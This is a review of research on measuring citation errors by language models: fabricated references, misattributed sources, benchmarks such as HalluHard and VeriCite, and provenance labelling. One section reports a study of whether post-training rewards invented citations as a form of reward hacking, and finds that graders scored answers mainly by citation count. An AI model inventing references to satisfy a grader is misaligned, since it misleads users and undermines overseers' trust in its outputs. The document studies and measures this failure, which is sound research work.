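Failing to find a book in an index is weak evidence that it doesn't exist if the index doesn't normally list books. Court cases raise the same problem, because academic indexes don't cover US case law. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a 2026 study by Zain Naboulsi, sensibly gives no weight to a failed search for a case in those indexes. If CourtListener, a database of court opinions, has no match either, the study classes the case as "unverifiable", not fabricated.

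For a book, the equivalent would be to search library catalogues and the publisher's list, and to leave the reference unresolved if those searches fail too. Calling a work non-existent requires stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues had such evidence for a supposed 2021 conference paper, because they checked the complete proceedings and it wasn't there.

Indexes can also list works that don't exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Xu and colleagues found one such entry for a 2018 article whose volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal, and they found no copy of the article anywhere.

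Some references attach a real identifier to an invented title. In one of Ansari's examples, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", the identifier leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. This is a non-existent reference because nobody published the work it describes, but a checker that only tests whether the link works would pass it. Ansari classed this as the main fault in only four of the 100 references but as a secondary fault in 29.

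*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model paired the exact title of a published study of fat tissue with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. This is a metadata error, because the title still leads to a real work.

### How often models invent references

Xu and colleagues also directly tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, which are now old. They asked each model for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science. They requested about 375,000 references in total and extracted 331,809, losing the rest mainly because replies were in the wrong format. For 166,876 of the extracted references (50.29%), no source contained a sufficiently similar title. This rate was 14.23% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1, the lowest, 50.92% for GPT-5, and 94.93% for Hunyuan-A13B,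 the highest.

They then checked 800 of these verdicts by hand. All 400 references that the checker had accepted were valid, and 392 of the 400 it had rejected were invalid. Most of the eight wrongly rejected references were to poorly indexed works or to sources that weren't papers. On this evidence, correcting for the checker's errors would lower the overall rate only to about 49%. However, the checker compared only titles, so it could accept a real title with invented authors or reject a real paper whose title the model had garbled.

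The rate also depends on what the tester asks for. Among references dated 2000, 27.61% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Most of the models can have seen little work from 2025 in training. The average also varied by field, from 28.80% in computation and language to 80.19% in digital libraries. A test that asks for recent work in a small field will therefore give a much higher rate for the same model than one that asks for classics.

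Topaz and colleagues tested models on a more realistic task in their September 2026 study. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They then searched four indexes for each title and reviewed every candidate match by hand. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, meaning the title matched no indexed paper. Another 30.9% gave a real title with a working identifier, and 12.0% gave a real title without one. The models declined to answer in the remaining 1.7%. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated.

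Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the prompts. When it did give a reference, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses and hardly ever declined. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated them in 98.4%. These rates may not hold for ordinary writing, because 50 of the 69 removed references were themselves published fabrications, and some of those passages may have had no obvious real source.

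The study also shows why metadata errors should be counted separately. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real title with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses. But Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Across all models, the usual mistake was to name the first author correctly and invent the others.

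Models with web search seem to cite nonexistent works far less often. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in July 2026, all with search. Among 7,676 citations matched to real studies, 3.0% had metadata errors. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, matched no real publication. GPT-5.5 produced no untraceable citations in this study. In the other medical study, where it had no search, it gave a real title and a working identifier in 75.8% of responses. The tasks differed, so search may not explain the whole gap.

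Models with search can still make up web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from invented ones. If an address doesn't load but the archive has a copy, the page once existed. If there is no copy, the paper counts the address as hallucinated. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses from ten older models and research agents were hallucinated. The archive has gaps, just as the indexes do, so some of the addresses counted as hallucinated may be real pages that were never saved.

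| Study | Models | Web search | What counts as non-existent | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13, released 2024–2025 | Switched on in half the runs, with no consistent effect | No title more than 0.9 similar | 331,809 references | 50.29% |
| Topaz and colleagues | 26, tested April and July 2026 | No | No matching title in four indexes | 24,518 responses, including refusals | 55.4% |
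| Liu, Jin and colleagues | 3, tested July 2026 | Yes | No real publication identified | About 7,700 citations | About 0.3% (calculated) |
| Rao and colleagues | 10, mostly from 2024–2025 | Yes | Address doesn't load and has no archived copy | Addresses, per model | 3.0% to 13.3% |

The similarity between the first two rates is largely a coincidence, because the models, tasks and denominators all differ. Xu and colleagues warn that turning on search through a third-party service may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

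### Subtracting the errors that came before

Untraceable references existed long before language models. Authors mistype titles, cite internal reports and copy each other's mistakes. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025. An audit that attributes every untraceable reference to language models will therefore overstate their effect.

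In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, published in May 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The share of references that matched nothing in the indexes was fairly stable until late 2022. They treat that share as a baseline that covers ordinary mistakes, extraction failures and gaps in the indexes, and attribute only the later excess to language models.

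In an invented example, 1.0% of references from 2021 have no match, compared with 1.4% from 2025. Of 100,000 references from 2025, 1,400 have no match. About 1,000 of those would be expected at the 2021 rate, so the estimate of hallucinated references is 400. Without subtracting the 1,000, the estimate would be 3.5 times as high.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in these collections for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. The percentages can't be compared directly with the rates for models, because they are for published text, after authors have had a chance to remove bad references. They also cover any tools the authors used, with or without search.

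The method can't identify which references are invented, and it assumes that the baseline would have stayed the same. If authors started citing more obscure sources, the excess would rise for reasons unrelated to language models. If they used models to tidy up their reference lists, ordinary errors would fall and the excess would understate the number of invented references. On arXiv, fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had a higher excess (a correlation of 0.44), which is some evidence that language models are causing the rise.

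A fixed test set has no earlier period to provide a baseline for subtraction. A tester can get a similar baseline by running references known to be real through the same checker and counting how many it flags.

### Does training reward invented references?

If a grader gives higher scores to answers with references but never looks them up, an invented reference raises the score as much as a real one. A model trained on such grades might learn to invent references. This would be a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Naboulsi tested this idea in a pre-registered study, for which he published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers.

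He wrote 900 questions on US case law, academic research and medicine. A third asked about well-known works, a third about obscure but real works, and a third about things that don't exist. Three open models answered them, each in four versions. One version was the base model, trained only to predict text, and the other three came from later stages of training, known as post-training. The main measure was the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

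His first hypothesis was that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure works, because real references to them are hard to recall and invented ones are hard to spot. The results did not support this. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% of answers in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as much on questions about well-known works. With only twelve model versions, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had specified. Adding three more raised the chance to 83%, and the predicted pattern still didn't appear.

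The results supported the second hypothesis, that asking for citations would increase fabrication more in post-trained models than in base models. The request raised the rate from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, so the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. Longer answers don't explain this, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning citations produced a rate 28 points lower in post-trained models. The fall in base models is less certain, because the original three rarely cited anything and the only one added later fabricated more when asked for citations.

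Naboulsi tested possible mechanisms in two smaller experiments. In the first, he predicted that a simple grader trained only on surface features of citations would score post-trained answers higher, and it did so in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the scores depended mostly on quantity. In the second, he predicted that fabricated citations could be identified from a model's internal activity. A detector trained on general true and false statements failed, but one trained on citations worked well. He could run this test only on an 8-billion-parameter model, not the 70-billion-parameter one he had planned to use.

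The results are consistent with reward hacking, but instruction-following may explain them more simply. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that tries to supply citations it doesn't know will invent some, whether or not anyone rewarded invention. Naboulsi acknowledges that his design can't separate these explanations, because he compared finished models and never changed the reward. He also tested no closed commercial models, and the absolute rates depend on a judge that he checked only against his own labels. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the experiment that *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* calls for, with some of the reward rules penalising references that don't exist.

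## Real sources that do not support the claim

A cited work can exist and still not support the claim. For example, one published article states that organic materials have contributed to electronic devices, and cites a study of how male moths choose between females. Liu and colleagues describe this case in *How Are Citations Wrong?* and report that a fault in the system that resolves DOIs led thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study. The claim is correct and the study is real, so this is a clear misattributed citation. Most cases are harder to judge because the cited work is on the right subject and supports something close to the claim.

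### What counts as support

A passage supports a claim if a reader who accepts the passage has to accept the whole claim, without adding anything from elsewhere. Graders need more detailed rules. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge to accept a paraphrase only if it is clearly equivalent to the source. The claim must not be more specific or more certain than the source, and the judge may not fill gaps by inference. If a claim has several parts, the source has to support all of them.

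Under these rules, partial support counts as no support. When answers are split into small claims, a grader can pass one half of a sentence and fail the other. This removes many cases of partial support, but some claims are hard to split.

A citing sentence can also overgeneralise from its source. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the source describes difficulties in analysing sentiment on Twitter, and the citing sentence extends them to all online social media. They distinguish this from partial support, where the passage does not address the unsupported part of the claim. Here, a grader can see from the Twitter passage alone that the claim is too broad. Writers also make the opposite error, presenting a general finding as if it applied only to a narrow case.

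A sentence can identify a source's subject correctly but misrepresent the kind of statement the source makes. One research team held three focus groups and cited a paper as recommending that number. The paper only reported how many focus groups each of 220 published studies had used, with a median of five and a range of 1 to 96. Its authors later objected that they had never recommended a sample size. They checked 205 articles that referred to their paper and found that 50.7% presented its descriptive findings as recommendations.

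Careful graders disagree about borderline cases. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited Carol Dweck's book on mindset for advice that included specific questions for physics students, such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge rejected the citation because those questions are not in the book. The human graders accepted it. An OpenAI model with web search also accepted it, on the grounds that the questions were consistent with the book's general advice. The rejection seems defensible because a reader who looks for the questions won't find them, but accepting the citation was not careless. In another example, a model cited a court case about the trademark "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns in trademarks. The judge accepted the citation, but a human grader rejected it because the court had not set out that rule.

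A claim may also need more than one source. "The trial in Norway was larger than the trial in Spain" may need a paper on each trial, and neither paper alone supports the comparison. A grader who checks one citation at a time would fail both citations. HalluHard's instructions for extracting legal claims have this weakness, because they require a separate entry for each authority and the judge then checks the whole description against that authority.

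The remedy is for the grader to read the cited passages together first, without drawing a new conclusion from them. Suppose one paper shows that a drug lowers blood pressure, and another shows that people with lower blood pressure have fewer strokes. Together they don't support the claim that the drug prevents strokes, because neither paper reports a test of that. The Norwegian and Spanish papers do support the comparison, because a reader only has to compare two stated numbers.

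### Citation precision and recall

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well an answer's citations support its claims. Recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support when read together. Precision is the share of citations that help to support their claim, either alone or by supplying a part that the claim's other citations lack. LongWiki's precision and recall differ from these because they compare claims with retrieved evidence and ignore the answer's own citations.

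The town, documents and answer in this example are invented. Four documents describe cycling in Elmsby. Document A is a council report that gives 40 km of cycle lanes in 2020, and document B gives 60 km in 2024. Document C is a survey in which 30% of the town's office workers cycled to work. Document D contains council minutes that record the opening of the first lane in 2016. A model answers a question about cycling in the town:

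> Elmsby had 60 km of cycle lanes in 2024 (B, C). The network was longer in 2024 than in 2020 (A, B). In Elmsby, 30% of residents cycle to work (C). The first lane opened in 2016 (A). The lanes halved the number of road deaths.

| Claim | Citations | Do they support it together? | Citations that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km in 2024 | B, C | Yes | B |
| Longer than in 2020 | A, B | Yes | A, B |
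| 30% of residents cycle to work | C | No: C covers only office workers | None |
| First lane opened in 2016 | A | No: the date is in D | None |
| Road deaths halved | None | No | None |

The citations support two of the five claims, so recall is 40%. Three of the six citations help, so precision is 50%.

A tester needs both measures because a model can easily raise either one. If it attached all four documents to every claim, recall would rise to 60%, because the claim about 2016 would now have document D to support it. But only four of the 20 citations would help support a claim, so precision would fall to 20%. If it wrote only the second sentence, it would score 100% on both, though a user would learn very little.

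Neither measure identifies the type of error. Three claims lower the recall in this example, but the 2016 date is correct, the 30% figure is true of a smaller group, and the claim about road deaths has no basis in any of the documents. A correct claim with no citation would also lower recall, even though a missing citation is neither a non-existent reference nor a misattributed one.

### HalluHard

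Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test citations in conversations rather than single answers. It has 950 opening questions, or seed questions, in four domains:

- **Legal cases (250).** Most come from an existing set of verified legal questions. A language model wrote 50 more from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- **Research questions (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had over 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.
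- **Medical guidelines (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
- **Coding (200).** These ask for programs in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

The tested model answers a seed question. A second language model then plays the user and writes two follow-ups, each based on the conversation so far, for a total of three turns. In the first three domains, each question ends with an instruction to cite a source in the text for every factual claim.

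The judge grades those three domains as follows:

1. **Extract claims.** A language model picks out claims that carry a citation. It skips expressions of uncertainty and works that the answer lists without using.
2. **Search.** Another model writes search queries and decides after each one whether it has enough evidence. It can search up to five times and gets five results each time. From each set of results, it typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF in full.
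3. **Select passages.** The system cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Give two verdicts.** GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited work exists and matches the details given, and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

HalluHard checks whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, and counts the claim as hallucinated if either check fails. The project's site, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it does not support the claim because it requires answers that do not change over time.

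The judge extracts only claims with citations, so it doesn't count uncited fabrications. The result is therefore closer to citation precision than to citation recall. For coding, the judge instead checks the whole response for packages and functions that don't exist, and counts the response as hallucinated if it finds one.

#### How well the judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students independently graded the claims in ten responses to research questions, which took around ten hours. They had about 120 claims in common. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on.

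| Comparison | Agreement on whether the reference is right | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed most closely with the students on whether sources supported claims, but it beat the OpenAI model by only about four claims. Its lead over SAFE is easier to explain, because SAFE reads the short extracts that a search engine displays, while HalluHard's judge can open the full text. In one case, SAFE rejected a correct citation to a long physics review because the extracts didn't mention the specific decay in the claim. Missing context like this explained half the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about support and SAFE was wrong.

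In the legal domain, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on support. Agreement may be somewhat inflated because the reviewer endorsed or rejected the judge's decision rather than grading the claim from scratch.

The judge extracted 128 claims, only one of which was a mistake, and missed none that the students had found. One or both students had overlooked seven of the valid claims.

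#### What the rates show

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 seed questions in each of the three cited domains and graded at most five claims per response, for up to 1,500 claims per model in each domain. For coding, they graded all 600 responses. The table gives some of their results, published in early 2026, for models released between August and December 2025. "Thinking" means that the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

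| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
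| DeepSeek Reasoner | No | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | No | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The averages are hard to interpret because they combine shares of claims in three domains with a share of responses in the fourth. They also obscure differences between domains. Web search sharply cut the rates for research and medicine but slightly raised GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions and Claude's on coding. The project's site gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which matches Claude's rate but not GPT-5.2's 38.2%.

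The rate can also vary with a model's effort setting. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 without search had a rate of 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort level Fan and colleagues tried.

In the cited domains, rates rose during a conversation. A model's input includes its own earlier answers, and it sometimes repeats an incorrect reference from them. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, so the claims in a conversation are not independent evidence.

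For research questions, Fan and colleagues also published separate failure rates for the two checks. The last column of this table is the combined rate minus the reference failure rate, which gives the share of claims whose reference passed but whose content failed.

| Model, research questions | Web search | Reference fails | Content fails | Either fails | Only content fails (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
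| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46.2% |

Web search cut Claude's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures, or claims left without support, from 83.9% to 29.5%. In the legal version of the judge's instructions, a claim that fails the reference check automatically fails the content check too, and the versions for other domains are similar. Part of the fall in content failures therefore comes from better references rather than more faithful use of them.

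The calculated column removes that overlap. With search, the share of claims that cited an acceptable reference that did not support them fell by half for Claude but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Search helped GPT-5.2 cite real papers, but the model still misdescribed nearly half of the papers it cited correctly.

Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Paper titles appear all over the web, but a paper's details are often only in its full text, which is frequently a PDF that the models couldn't open from their search results. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic sources, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. If these explanations are right, Claude's lower rate may come partly from choosing sources that are easier to read, and the gap might be smaller in a test that gave both models the same papers.

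### Separating misattribution from fabrication

HalluHard's combined rate doesn't measure how many claims were untrue, because it counts a claim as failed if either the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In one response, a model cited a 1992 physics education article as running from page 637 to page 644. The judge found that it ended on page 645 and failed the reference, but the human grader accepted it. An error of one page counts the same as an invented court ruling, even if the article supports the whole claim.

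The content check has a similar limit. It compares a claim only with the work cited for it, so it cannot distinguish a correct claim with the wrong citation from a fabricated one. In an invented example, the cited work fails to support 30% of the claims made by each of two models. Out of every hundred claims, the first model makes 25 that are correct but cite the wrong paper and five that are fabricated. The second makes five that are correct but miscited and 25 that are fabricated. Both have the same rate, although the first needs better references and the second gives users five times as many fabrications.

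A second check can separate these cases. Whenever a citation does not support its claim, the grader looks for support in the rest of the test's reference evidence.

| Does the cited work support the claim? | Does the reference evidence support it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No error |
| No, though the work is real | Yes | Misattributed citation |
| No | No | Fabricated claim |
| Yes | No | Review by a person |

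In the Elmsby answer, the claim that the first lane opened in 2016 fails the first check but passes the second, because document D gives the date, so its citation is misattributed. The claims about residents and road deaths fail both checks and count as fabricated. This is harsh for the 30% figure, which would be correct if it said "office workers", but no document supports it as written. The citation of document C for the 60 km claim is also misattributed, because the claim is correct but C has no information about the length of the lanes. In total, two of the five claims are fabricated and two of the six citations are misattributed. The precision and recall scores did not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

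The last row of the table covers two cases. If a model finds a good source that the tester overlooked, the tester should add it to the reference evidence and regrade every model's answers. If a model accurately repeats a bad source, the claim is fabricated by the definition used here, even though its citation is accurate.

SAFE does something like the second check on open-ended answers. For each claim, it writes a search query, adds the results to what it has found so far, and repeats this for five rounds. It then judges whether the results support the claim, regardless of what the answer cited. A tester could run HalluHard's content check first, then a search like SAFE's on the claims that fail. The search should open full documents because a grader who sees only short extracts could count a misattributed citation as a fabrication. For a fixed test set, the tester also has to save the documents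 so that every model's answers are checked against the same evidence.

Overgeneralised claims show why the second check is necessary. A grader who reads only the Twitter paper can't tell whether the broad claim about sentiment analysis is fabricated or is correct but cited to the wrong source. The claim is correct if other studies have found the same difficulties on several social networks, and fabricated if nobody has studied the other networks.

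The check can also pass citations that it should reject. Liu and colleagues found a paper on concrete that was cited for the claim that new developments in technology have a significant impact on human life. Almost any document would support a claim that vague. A search can also return many pages that repeat a claim from one weak source. For example, a search for whether the focus-group paper recommended a sample size would return about a hundred articles that treat it as if it did.

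### How a citation misrepresents its source

VeriCite, the dataset that Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, contains 1,453 citations, each paired with the passage that should justify it. Of these, 504 are correct. The other 949 fall into nine categories according to how the passage differs from the claim, and each has a written explanation of the fault.

| Category | Citations | What is wrong |
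|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 431 | Nothing in the source supports the claim |
| Entity error | 116 | A name, place or similar detail is wrong |
| Opposite | 92 | The claim reverses the finding |
| Numeric error | 85 | A key number is wrong |
| Over-generalisation | 74 | The claim is broader than the finding |
| Over-specific | 61 | The claim is narrower than the finding |
| Tortured phrase | 47 | An odd phrase replaces a standard term, such as "human-made consciousness" for artificial intelligence |
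| Partial evidence | 25 | The source supports only part of the claim |
| Other | 18 | None of the above, or unclear |

To test the categories, two annotators independently labelled the same citations. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.763 for 15 citations from one part of the dataset and 0.634 for 49 from the other. This suggests that people can apply the categories with some consistency, though 15 citations is a very small sample for ten possible labels. Where the annotators agreed, a machine-learning expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels in the first group and all of them in the second.

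Liu and colleagues then gave eight language models the citations, passages and definitions, and asked them to choose one of the ten labels. They scored the answers on all ten labels and then, after merging the nine error labels into one, on the split between correct and incorrect citations.

Their main measure was macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of citations given that label that should have it, and recall is the share of citations that should have the label that were given it. F1 is their harmonic mean, as in LongWiki. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all the labels, so the 25 citations with partial evidence count as much in total as the 504 correct ones. For example, if 90 of 100 citations were correct, ten overgeneralised, and a judge labelled all 100 correct, the judge would be right 90% of the time. Its F1 would be about 95% for "correct" but zero for "over-generalisation",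 giving a macro-F1 of only 47%.

| Average over models | Macro-F1, ten labels | Share right, ten labels | Macro-F1, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking (8 models) | 53.5% | 76.1% | 94.5% |
| Without thinking (7 models) | 39.7% | 69.3% | 93.3% |

Models can therefore detect a wrong citation far more reliably than they can identify what is wrong with it. With thinking on, their F1 was 92% to 99% for "no evidence", but only 28% to 53% for over-generalisation and 19% to 43% for partial evidence. Thinking helped most with claims that were too broad or too narrow. Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse with thinking, and a rerun gave much the same result. Models also missed some apparently easy errors, such as a wrong name or a tortured phrase. Their written reasoning shows that they tended to correct these errors silently, then judge the corrected sentence.

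However, the reported two-label average of 94.5% looks too high. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model called correct, so its F1 for "correct" should be the same in both versions. Liu and colleagues put that F1 between 78% and 86% with thinking on, so even with a perfect F1 for "incorrect", no model's two-label macro-F1 could exceed 93%. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two come from different calculations. If the F1 for "correct" is right, the two-label scores should be roughly 80% to 90%. That is still far above 54%, but a judge scoring 80% would make many more mistakes than one scoring 95%.

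#### Deliberately distorted citations

VeriCite's incorrect citations are mostly artificial. Some came from SciCiteVal, an earlier dataset that already contained distorted citations, so annotators only had to classify and explain them. The rest came from QASPER, a set of questions and answers about language-processing papers. Annotators turned each answer into a correct citing sentence, then rewrote it to introduce a chosen error while keeping it fluent.

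Adding errors to citations deliberately lets the tester know what is wrong with each one and produce enough examples of rare errors to measure them. Collecting natural errors takes far longer. To check that their error categories also occur naturally, Liu and colleagues looked for published examples and found at least one for every category except "other".

But the mix of errors reflects the annotators' choices. In VeriCite, 65% of citations are incorrect, whereas a 2015 review of medical journals by Jergas and Baethge, cited by Liu and colleagues, estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with 11.9% major errors. As with checkers for non-existent references, a larger share of an equally skilled judge's alarms would be false on those journals, because errors are rarer there. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Changing 30% to 50% creates a plain contradiction, whereas a model's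 partly accurate account of a paper may be as arguable as the Dweck citation.

VeriCite also supplies the relevant passage, so its scores don't measure the ability to find it. HalluHard's judge has to search the source itself, and it checks claims as models wrote them, with no planted errors. The judge's 88% agreement with the students is probably a better guide to how a judge would perform on real answers, even though it comes from only ten responses.

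Distorting a sentence also tends to make the claim false, which is a different error from misattribution. If the source reports side effects in 30% of participants and the annotator changes the figure to 50%, the claim becomes untrue, and no other citation would support it. To create a misattributed citation, a tester has to keep the correct claim and replace its source with a real one that does not support it.

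## Wrong labels for the kind of evidence

An answer can make a correct claim, cite the right source and still mislead the reader about how good the evidence is. In an invented example, a newspaper prints the sentence "A council spokesman said a survey found that 62% of residents want the new bridge." A model that has the article in front of it answers:

> The newspaper surveyed residents and found that 62% want the new bridge.

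The figure matches the article, and the article is the right source to cite. But the newspaper was repeating what a spokesman said about a survey and did not conduct one itself.

Provenance labels can describe four different things about a claim. A tester has to grade them separately, because different evidence settles each one.

| What the label describes | Possible labels | In the bridge answer | What settles it |
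|---|---|---|---|
| How the sentence relates to the source text | Quotation, compression, inference | No label given | Comparing the sentence with the passage |
| Where the claim came from | Supplied document, background knowledge, the model's own inference | Document: correct | Searching the supplied documents for the claim |
| How the source knew | First-hand, relayed | First-hand: wrong | Tracing the report back to whoever established the fact |
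| Type and standing of the study | Trial, observational study, survey; peer-reviewed, preprint, retracted | Survey: correct | The study's methods section, and its publication record on a stated date |

An answer that gives the 62% without labelling the evidence for it tells the reader less, but it contains no wrong label. If the task requires labels, the tester should count missing labels separately from wrong ones.

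### Quotation, compression or inference

*TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can find the source sentences behind each sentence of a text and label every link. The labels are quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference and "others", which covers everything else, including contradictions.

For the reference labels, three search methods each picked the ten source sentences most similar to the target, and the system kept those found by at least two methods. GPT-4o then chose and labelled the links. Eight graduate students spent about 510 hours checking its work on 5,199 English and Chinese sentences and adding links it had missed.

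Different annotators independently labelled a tenth of the examples. Their agreement on the type of link, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa for several annotators, ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, depending on the language and the number of documents. Zhu and colleagues consider this reliable, but it means that careful people quite often disagree about whether a sentence compresses its source or infers something from it, so no model can be expected to match the reference labels perfectly.

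The definitions also vary between tests. A close paraphrase is a compression in TROVE but a quotation in *GenProve*, which otherwise borrows TROVE's labels. Zhu and colleagues also count generalisation as a form of inference. The claim that extended a finding about Twitter to all social media would therefore be correctly labelled an inference, even though the passage doesn't support it. So checking the label can't replace checking whether the passage supports the claim.

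In TROVE, the model labels existing text, while GenProve trains a model to write the labels as it answers. GenProve's dataset drops the label "others" as too rare and too vague. GPT-4o again proposed the labels, and people checked them. Training starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model first learns to imitate annotated answers, then gets rewards for writing answers that resemble the reference answer and for giving the right links.

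A link scores only if the document, the sentence and the label all match the reference. With the documents supplied, the GenProve model, trained from Qwen3-8B, had an F1 of 51.2%, up from 32.5% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9% and GPT-5 scored 17.9%. A model also loses the point if it links to a different sentence with the same information, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it mislabelled four-fifths of its evidence. When only the document had to match, the GenProve model scored 92.4%, so most of its lost points came from choosing a sentence or label within the right document that didn't match the reference. To measure labels alone, a tester could score them only where the model has linked to the right sentence.

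Nearly all the improvement came from imitation, since F1 was already 50.5% before the reward stage. Removing the reward for resembling the reference answer raised F1 to 60.3% but made the answers much less like the reference ones. A model can get better at labelling its evidence while its answers get worse, so a test of labels should also report the quality of the answers.

Models labelled quotations most accurately and inferences much less accurately, even though readers most need a warning when a conclusion is the model's own.

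### Document, background knowledge or the model's own inference

Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, describe a research tool for the internal records of tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical companies. It runs on Anthropic's Claude. The user selects documents, and the model can't look anything up outside them, although it still has whatever it learned in training. INDRA marks sentences that go beyond the documents with three tags:

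- DK (domain knowledge) marks a claim that relies on the model's training.
- INT (interpretation) marks an inference that goes beyond a literal reading of the documents.
- PS (perspective shift) marks a passage that the user asked for from a particular viewpoint, such as that of an oil executive.

A script that follows fixed rules and uses no language model adds the DK tag to any claim it can't verify in the loaded documents. The model doesn't assign the tag because its account of where it got a claim is also generated text and can be as wrong as the claim. Akselrad and Proctor also point out that models are more likely to make up quotations when quoting from memory than when quoting from loaded documents.

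In early work with the tool, the model cited a real 1971 letter by its archive number, though the user had never loaded the letter. The model had apparently memorised the number in training. It labelled the citation as background knowledge, but a script would catch such a case even without the label.

A script can confirm that a claim is in the documents, but not that the model got it from there. If a memo and a thousand web pages all give the same date, nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used. This hardly matters for a test, because a reader who sees "according to the documents" wants to know whether the documents contain the claim. The INT tag is harder to check because an inference isn't stated in the documents, so a text search can't distinguish a sound deduction from something the model remembered. A person or a judge has to decide whether the conclusion follows.

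Akselrad and Proctor compared INDRA with Claude Sonnet 5 on the same documents. Sonnet 5 without the safeguards credited real quotations to the wrong document 5.1% of the time with a light load of documents and 9.2% with a heavy one. INDRA's rates were 0.5% and 0.6%. None of INDRA's 3,643 quotations was fabricated, partly because the script removes quotations that fail its check before the user sees them. These figures don't measure how often the tags are right.

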